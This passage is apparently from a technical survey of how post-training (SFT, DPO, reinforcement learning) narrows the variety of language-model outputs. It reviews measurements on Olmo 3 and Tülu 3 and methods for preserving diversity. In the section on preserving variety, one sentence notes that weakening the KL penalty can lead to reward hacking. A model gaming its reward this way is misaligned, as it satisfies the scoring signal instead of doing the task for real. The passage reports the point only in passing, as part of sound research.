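The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy of the weights after every stage of training. The 13 checkpoints comprise the base model and three lines of descent from it:

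- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contains about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data contains about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then goes through the same two later stages.
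- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Six versions apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each checkpoint 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning, so the scores describe only the final answers. Their main score is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, measured with an embedding model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

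| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up almost equally narrow, but they lose their variety at different stages. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores for four of the tasks in the Instruct line, where 0 would mean that all 16 answers were identical in meaning:

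| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

Stories and contested topics lost most of their variety at SFT. News summaries lost slightly more at DPO. In mathematics, DPO restored some variety, and reinforcement learning then removed nearly twice as much. A single figure for the effect of DPO is therefore a poor guide to any particular use of the model.

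Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether the Think models gave similar answers because they always reasoned first. They made the models answer without reasoning. On most tasks this hardly changed the variety of the answers, though accuracy fell by up to 32% on the harder ones. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, and that skipping the reasoning restores no variety on any task.

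Their own scores for summaries contradict the second part. On Reddit posts, the final Think model scored 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. Scores on the two news datasets also rose sharply without reasoning. But the summaries got much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from poor ones.

### Where the lines are not comparable

Instruct's SFT started from Think-SFT rather than the base model, so the first table does not directly compare narrow and broad training data. Think-SFT had 38% of the original variety left, and the second round of SFT, on broader data, brought it back up to 62%. The 38% loss shown for Instruct is therefore the net result of a larger loss in the first round and a partial recovery in the second.

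The recovery shows that SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. But nobody knows how much variety a base model would have lost if trained on the Instruct data alone. The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, since only one contains long reasoning.

The order of the stages also matters. Most of the variety had already gone by the end of Think's SFT, so DPO had little left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO compresses a model more when its answers are still spread out, because the preferred and rejected answers then differ more. If so, a small loss of variety during DPO doesn't show that the DPO data was harmless, since the same pairs might have removed much more from a less collapsed model.

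RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that has barely changed will naturally keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In story writing, an AI judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's only half the time. Even so, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half their variety on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

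Both full lines also used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. This differs from RLHF with a reward model trained on raters' judgments, so these figures can't rule out RLHF as a cause of narrowing. DPO is the closest stage to RLHF in this experiment.

### More varied words, fewer ideas

On most tasks, the answers became less varied in meaning but not in wording, and on some the wording became much more varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting distinct sequences of one to five tokens across the 16 answers, correcting for length. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

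Lexical measures count rewordings of the same joke as varied, and tuned models write fluently enough to express one idea in many ways.

The base model may also score low for wording simply because it gets stuck in repetition loops within a story, which lower the count even if every story has a different plot. Tuning that stops the loops would then raise the score for wording without adding any ideas.

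Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score to express the loss of variety in meaning as a number of answers. Like the measure defined in the first section, it is an effective number of distinct answers, but it is calculated from the similarities between answers, without sorting them into groups. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. The average score over all tasks fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, and for GSM8K the tuned models scored 1.3.

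Embedding scores can miss disagreement, because two answers can resemble each other while taking opposite sides. On contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning by the embedding measure, but a classifier that detects contradictions between texts still found more contradiction than agreement among its answers. For Instruct, it found more agreement than contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of views or just inconsistency.

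### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A base model that solves half of its problems produces many different wrong answers. Training that removes these wrong answers reduces variety harmlessly. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety both over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones.

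Suppose variety over all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and variety among correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The first drop is 0.20 and the second is 0.10, so half of the loss persists after the wrong answers are set aside. By this calculation, the share of the loss that reflects real narrowing was:

| Task | Narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
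| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So the loss of variety is mostly harmless on one task but mostly real on another. The programming figures warrant some caution because they come from an embedding model built for ordinary sentences, which may miss differences between two programs that do the same job.

Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one, because repeated attempts help most when they don't all fail in the same way. The Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

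The method doesn't work for stories or contested topics, where there is no list of correct answers. Off-topic text from a base model also raises its variety score, so part of the 63% fall for stories could be the loss of irrelevant text. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which shows that quality rose a great deal but not how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

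Shypula and colleagues (2025) counted variety only among outputs that passed a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues, they found that preference-tuned models retain more variety among these high-quality outputs. An invented example shows how this can be true of a model that has narrowed. Suppose a base model writes 100 coffee jokes, and ten of them work, all different. A tuned model also writes 100, and 95 work, but 80 of those are the same pun about mugging and the rest bring the number of different jokes to 15. The tuned model produces more distinct jokes that work, 15 against ten, even though it tells most users the same one.

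### A second model, tested on poems

Zhang and colleagues made a smaller stage-by-stage comparison with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They sampled 30 poem continuations from each checkpoint for each of 100 prompts and measured the average distance in meaning between the samples. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%.

SFT removed 24.6 points and DPO removed 10, but each stage cut the remaining variety by about half. Unlike Olmo 3's Instruct line, this model's SFT started directly from the base model, so the comparison avoids that confound. But it covers only one task and doesn't separate good poems from bad ones.

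Some of the lost variety remained in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several poems together with their probabilities, the score stayed near 30% at every stage. Much of what the ordinary prompt measures is therefore the model's default choice, and the model can still produce other poems when prompted differently.

### Models that are too varied

If SFT causes so much of the loss, does imitation itself narrow a model? Skobelev and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and compare the model with the people or programs it is supposed to imitate. For separate answers with probabilities p, the chance of a coincidence is

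C = Σ p²

and the collision ratio is R = C(model)/C(target). If four jokes are equally common in the target, C is 0.25. A model that tells one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has a C of 0.52, so R is about 2.1 and the model repeats itself too much. Swap the two around, so that the target strongly favours one joke and the model tells all four equally often, and R is about 0.48. Skobelev and colleagues call this over-dispersion. The model offers more variety than the people it imitates.

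They also prove a limit on the error:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

The KL divergence here averages over the target's answers, which is the direction that SFT minimises. As the model gets closer to the target by this measure, its variety has to approach the target's. The limit is loose, because the formula allows a gap of up to 0.66 in the first example, where the actual gap is 0.27. But the limit does rule out a model that imitates its target almost perfectly and is still much narrower.

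With limited data, a model can learn to repeat itself too much or too little. Random differences between training runs increase repetition on average. The model's starting habits can increase or reduce it, depending on how much they overlap with the target's most common answers.

To test this on real data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate on every survey. In a test on human solutions to programming problems, which measured repetition by code similarity, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. Some were too varied and others not varied enough, and fine-tuning moved both kinds towards the human level.

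The result fits the Olmo 3 measurements better than the paper's title might suggest. SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples. A model trained on examples from thousands of people can therefore become more varied, while a student that perfectly imitates a teacher that tells the mugging pun 90 times out of 100 will tell it just as often. But survey answers and short programs are easier to match than open-ended writing, so the experiments don't show how much human data a chatbot would need.

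### Losing views the model could once express

A model's default answers can lose variety even if the model can still be steered to give other answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether tuning also makes models harder to steer. They trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. Each training run consistently favoured one side.

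Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, which is what they were trained to do. More worryingly, they also increasingly gave the trained side's answer when the prompt described the opposite side and told them to answer accordingly. They had followed such instructions well at the start of training, and the decline extended to topics that were absent from the training data.

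In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the description. Less often, it still recognised the right answer but did not follow the instruction. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left most of the model's default preference in place. The loss appeared later in free-form answers. Some models that had stopped choosing the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

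Dierking and colleagues found the same pattern with RLHF on one model and DPO on another, and it grew worse as they weakened the constraint keeping each model close to its original version. SFT produced it too, so a reward isn't necessary. The common factor was training that always favoured one side. Developers of commercial models mix many objectives, so the size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to its size in ChatGPT or Claude. But the experiment does show that users may not be able to change a narrow default.

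### Similar answers from different models

The comparisons so far have been within one family of models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 70 models from many developers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, chose 100 of them and drew 50 answers per request from each model. On an embedding scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

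Some matches were exact. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 most similar answers to each request from the output of 25 models, and these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive style, all 50 would have come from one model.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned how much of this was real convergence. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that because they share a subject. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that this figure only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the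 same request that expressed different ideas as the baseline. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lowest of the between-model averages.

The researchers still found an effect under the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% among all pairs of answers to the same request, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. High similarity was therefore two to three times as common among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas.

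The two teams also disagree about the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original team's data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. In their own newer data, 81% mentioned a river, and many other comparisons appeared less often. Much of that variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was just 1.9. The correction therefore makes this example look more concentrated, although time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

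Neither team has a set of human answers to compare against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that an AI had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might favour that comparison heavily too.

Neither study compares tuned models with their base models, so the results don't show which training stage causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes. Outputs would also converge in this way if developers drew their SFT examples from the same few teacher models, or if raters shared a taste for familiar text.

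Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reward models score answers differently even when people value them equally. Some of the drop in agreement is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens when the answers differ less in quality. But if part of the drop reflects real disagreement, training would amplify distinctions that raters didn't make.

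### Reward against imitation

The three lines that went through both SFT and DPO give a rough idea of how the blame divides.

| | Variety left after SFT | Share of that removed by DPO | Variety left after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 11% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 37% | 39% |
| Tülu 3, poems | 46% | 48% | 24% |

SFT accounts for 94% of the variety lost by the end of DPO in Think, 62% in Instruct and 71% in Tülu 3. Preference tuning accounts directly for the remaining 6% to 38%, so on this evidence it was wrong to blame RLHF for all of the loss. But preference tuning is still a substantial cause, because where SFT had left a model with a reasonable amount of variety, DPO removed between a third and a half of what remained.

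These shares measure when the loss happened, but its cause may be earlier. Think learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and much of Instruct's data came from GPT models. Developers had already tuned those teachers with rewards. If rewards narrowed a teacher's answers, a student trained to imitate them also becomes narrower during SFT, even without any reward of its own. Training for text-davinci-002 combined imitation and reward differently, because labellers' ratings determined which outputs the model would imitate.

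Imitation could also narrow a student whose teachers were varied. A dataset with one answer per prompt contains only one of the answers the teacher might have given, and a student trained hard on it may memorise that answer. Sampling the teachers would help to show where the variety was lost. If QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 give 16 varied answers to the prompts on which Think gives 16 similar ones, then Think lost the variety while learning from them. If the teachers' answers are just as similar, the variety was lost in the teachers' training, and some of the narrowing listed under imitation in the table should be attributed to reward.

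## Methods for preserving variety and what they cost

Developers can try to protect variety by changing the training objective, the preference pairs, how the model generates answers during training, a later round of fine-tuning, or the prompt. Foresighted policy optimisation and pooling preference data, described earlier, instead address errors in the reward model.

A stronger KL penalty can preserve variety, but it gives up much of the benefit of tuning. *SAGE* (2026) reviews efforts to weaken or replace the penalty in training on checkable answers. These changes can make a model more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. But weakening the penalty often destabilises training, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

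### Changing what training aims for

Suppose again that the reference policy produces four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and that typicality bias gives them scores of 0.82, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.54, respectively. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the ordinary objective produces the most common joke 64% of the time and the rarest 1%.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. For each batch of answers, the procedure is:

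1. Count every answer with a reward R of at least τ, a chosen threshold, as good.
2. Take the good answer with the highest probability under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].
4. Leave all other rewards alone, and train as usual.

With the threshold τ at 0.5, all four jokes pass. The most common one is the anchor and keeps its score of 0.82, while the others rise to 0.85, 0.89 and 0.96. In the exact solution, the bonus for rarity cancels the effect of a joke's low reference probability, so each joke has a 25% probability. With τ at 0.6, the rarest joke falls below the threshold, so it keeps its score of 0.54 and its optimal probability is only 0.5%.

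MARA overwrites the scores of the answers that pass, which removes the effect of typicality bias among them. It also removes score differences that reflect real quality, so a joke that barely passes becomes as common as the best one. MARA can't make a joke more common if that joke never appears in a batch.

On the task of producing a random 1 or 2, where ordinary training nearly always collapsed, many MARA runs gave the two numbers almost equally often. The results were more mixed when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model. They added MARA to a standard algorithm called RLOO, with the KL penalty in either direction:

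| | Reward from a separate model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Quality held up, and the reward used in training fell by only about 1%, but variety of meaning did not recover. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the rise to 4.62 is likely to be more than noise. GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves variety with no loss of quality, which overstates the gain in variety in this test.

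One possible reason is that MARA's target gives every acceptable string of words the same probability, which would favour new wording over new ideas. If one joke has 50 acceptable wordings and another has only one, the first joke gets 50 times the probability of the second.

Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Training maximises

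E[r(x, y)] + λ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy term and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy term. When λ equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise, the optimum is the ordinary optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/λ and rescaled. The method therefore works like a temperature of λ/β applied to whole answers. Setting λ/β to 2 lowers the probability of the most common of the four jokes from 64% to 47% and raises that of the rarest from 1% to 6%.

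This flattening also makes bad answers more common. At λ/β = 3, the four jokes return to about 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but a bad answer that made up one in 10,000 completions at the ordinary optimum would make up about one in 47.

Ordinary temperature has a worse problem, because it flattens the probabilities for each token separately and one bad token can ruin the rest of an answer. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model writing two-sentence stories about a doctor kept calling her Dr. Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of its stories turned into non-words and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning also lost quality as λ/β rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense, even at the highest settings. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the researchers compared the methods on every pairing of three quality measures with three variety measures. Soft Preference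 Learning offered a better trade-off than temperature in all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried in six.

Given up to 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, models trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than models trained with ordinary DPO, and they needed only 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. More variety lowered accuracy on the first attempt, so the method helps only when someone can check many attempts and keep a correct one.

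*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If ten samples contain the four jokes 4, 3, 2 and 1 times and every joke has a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. The two most common jokes fall below the ten-sample average of 4, so the update makes them less likely and the two rarer ones more likely.

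Without a KL penalty, this process balances when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. The table compares the targets for the four jokes with their biased scores.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 2.4 |
| Soft Preference Learning, λ/β = 2 | 47% | 31% | 17% | 6% | 3.3 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 29% | 27% | 24% | 19% | 4.0 |
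| MARA, τ = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |

Making an answer's probability proportional to its reward does little to filter out poor answers when there are many of them. If a prompt has four good jokes with a reward of 1 each and 100 poor ones with a reward of 0.1 each, the poor ones together get 71% of the probability. The theory also assumes that no reward is negative, but reward models often give negative scores.

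On HypoSpace, a set of puzzles where each problem has a known, finite list of valid answers, the method increased the share of those answers that the trained model produced. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the share rose from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. The gain depends on the number of samples per prompt, since a small group gives a poor estimate of each answer's frequency. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, groups of four samples reached only 18%. Large groups can make training unstable, because very rare answers get very large rewards unless the software caps those rewards.

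Somebody also has to decide when two answers are the same, which is easy for a puzzle but hard for a story. The method doesn't work with PPO when PPO uses a learned estimate of future reward, as it commonly does in RLHF.

The same paper reports large gains in the search for drug molecules, but its baseline looks weak. On one task, an established method called REINVENT found a single good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested REINVENT with reward functions adapted from the same source, and their version found 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. In their tests, MARA found only roughly 4% to 12% more good molecules than REINVENT.

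### Choosing different preference pairs

Training pairs usually match the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the pairs are chosen. Its method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. Answers within a set percentage, ρ, of the top of the score range are candidates for the preferred answer, and those within ρ of the bottom are candidates for the rejected one. DivPO then pairs the most unusual high scorer, as the preferred answer, with the most typical low scorer, as the rejected one.

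If scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 20%, the preferred answer must score at least 0.8 and the rejected one at most 0.2. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as the usual one. Raising ρ gives the method a larger choice of unusual answers but lowers the score they need. Developers can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, how often its words occur in the other answers, or a rating from another AI model.

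In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, home city and occupation, and it named more than 10% of the people Astrid. After DivPO, the model's 10,000 answers were up to 45.6% more varied than after DPO with newly generated pairs, and their quality was slightly better. On a second task, writing five keywords for a story, variety rose by 74.6% at similar win rates.

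Every correctly formatted description of a person earned the same reward, so the software could pair a rare description as the preferred answer with a common one as the rejected answer. It can't do that with the four jokes if they all score well, because the rejected joke must have a low score. The most common good joke then becomes less likely only as rarer ones become more likely. In the test that generated descriptions of people, Lanchantin and colleagues also had to add ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to limit a loss of quality.

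These methods also require more computation. The story task used 100 generated answers for each of 5,000 training prompts. Generating new pairs throughout training gave up to 9.1% more variety than using a fixed set, but it takes more computing power. In ordinary DPO, new pairs made the collapse worse, because as the model's output narrowed, so did the data it was trained on.

A broader SFT dataset might prevent some of the loss of variety before preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting example answers from many differently trained models instead of one or two. But they haven't tested this on its own, and they warn that it may only delay the loss, because their narrow and broad training lines ended up almost equally uniform.

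### Training one model to play several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, which lets users switch variety on. During training, one model answers each prompt six times, with a different instruction each time: "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The roles have no personalities at the start. Each answer receives a quality reward, plus a bonus based on how far its meaning is from the nearest of the other five. Measuring distance to the nearest answer prevents five near-identical answers from receiving a large bonus because of one outlier.

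An answer gets the variety bonus only if it passes a quality threshold, which stops the model from collecting it with nonsense. To set the threshold, MODA scores five answers from the original model to the same prompt:

threshold = lowest score + a · (highest score − average score)

The setting *a* controls how strict the test is. For example, if the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold is 3, below the original model's average. Separate penalties discourage long answers, changes of language and mentions of the role.

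The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades across its roles, while the original gave 18. On four tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, it scored 0.482 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO. Its average score on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points above the original model's and 7.0 above DivPO's.

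The comparison with DivPO is more informative than the one with the original model, which had no extra training. The variety score resembles the training bonus, since both measure distances between text embeddings, so the count of blues is a useful separate check. Part of the variety comes from the changing prompt, and a chatbot would have to rotate the roles between users or conversations to benefit from it.

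Leaving out the role gives a single ordinary answer, which suits questions such as when Einstein was born. None of the methods above allows that choice after training.

### Fine-tuning towards a known target

A developer whose model is already too narrow can fine-tune it on answers with the right amount of variety. The survey and programming experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, described in the last section, suggest that this can correct both too little and too much variety. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes much less compute than retraining the whole model.

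Suppose the target is the reference policy's mix of the four jokes. Two answers then match with probability 0.30 in the target and 0.49 in the tuned model, so the collision ratio, R, is 0.49/0.30, or about 1.6. Fine-tuning should bring R towards 1.

An R of 1 doesn't prove that the repair worked, because a model that told the rarest joke 40% of the time and the most common one 10% would also score 1. The theoretical guarantee ensures that the two probabilities differ by less than 0.05 only if the model's KL divergence from the target is below 0.0025, and in this example the divergence starts at 0.26. The experiments provide better evidence that the method works with realistic amounts of data than the guarantee does.

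The main difficulty is finding the data. Surveys record thousands of people's answers to the same question, but few datasets contain thousands of good replies to one ordinary chat request. Choosing a target also means deciding whose variety the model should copy. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could also weaken other behaviors learned in preference tuning, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Asking for several answers at once

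Changing how a model is used takes fewer resources than retraining it. But sampling settings alone often fail to recover meaningful variety, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. The most likely answer to the ordinary request is a familiar joke, while the most likely answer to the new one is a varied list. Software can show the whole list or draw one joke from it. The request can also specify answers with probabilities below 10% or 1%, and variety rises as this limit falls.

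The experiment used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. In a separate study, 30 people per task rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety of meaning | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
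| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, variety of meaning | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, variety of meaning | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does, adds very little for jokes, since a plain list already gives about 90% of the improvement on both measures. For stories, people barely noticed any benefit from a plain list, and nearly all of the improvement came with Verbalized Sampling.

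*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that Verbalized Sampling has no consistent advantage over a plain request for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. These questions are closer to the joke test than to the story test, so the two studies may not disagree.

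The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowers quality somewhat, and more so in smaller models. Scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which graded the answers, fell by an average of 4.3 points for the smaller models (GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 2.7 for the larger ones (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The larger models also gained about 1.5 times as much variety as the smaller ones. Having the model reason before it writes the list almost removed the loss in smaller models and improved quality in larger ones, but it required more text. Quality also drops if the list is too long. A user who wants one joke also pays for the other four the model generates.

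### Can prompting undo the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety "at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But Zhang and colleagues seem to have recovered much of the lost variety with a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. After DPO, Tülu 3 kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% with a direct request.

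The two teams tried very different changes. Karouzos and colleagues only stopped Olmo 3's Think models from reasoning before answering, and still asked for one answer. This doesn't show that every other prompt would fail, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence supports.

Both teams measured the average distance in meaning between answers, but they sampled the answers differently. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 separate answers. In Verbalized Sampling, five answers come from one response, and the earlier ones are in the model's context as it writes, which makes repetition easier to avoid. A high score for Verbalized Sampling therefore doesn't mean that separate users would get different lists. If every user got the same five jokes, a set of 30 answers would contain only five different jokes, but the average distance between the answers could still be fairly high.

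The narrow default is in the weights, as Karouzos and colleagues say, but so are other answers, which a different prompt can bring out. Prompting doesn't change the default, so the next person who asks for one joke still gets the usual pun. It also recovered only part of the lost variety. With Verbalized Sampling, Tülu 3's diversity score stayed about the same from SFT onwards, well below the base model's. This suggests that DPO mostly changed which poem the model produces first, and that SFT removed some variety that this prompt doesn't bring back. However, some of the base model's extra variety may have come from bad poems.

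The missing experiment is to use Verbalized Sampling on all 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, take one answer from each of 16 separate lists, and compare only the good answers.

### When narrow output is better

More variety isn't always an improvement. When a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time, and accuracy is the best measure of success. Even when several solutions pass an automatic check, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that an unusual one may be risky or expensive to carry out. It recommends reporting errors and practical costs next to any count of distinct solutions.

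Karouzos and colleagues' results on school mathematics show that a reliable model gains little from variety. Taking the most common of 16 answers added only 0.4 points to the final Think model's already high accuracy, but it added 24 points to the base model's, because the base model's mistakes differed from one another.

Narrowing is harmful when a model's most frequent answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking a vote among repeated answers made every model less accurate than answering once, because the models mostly repeated the same misconception.
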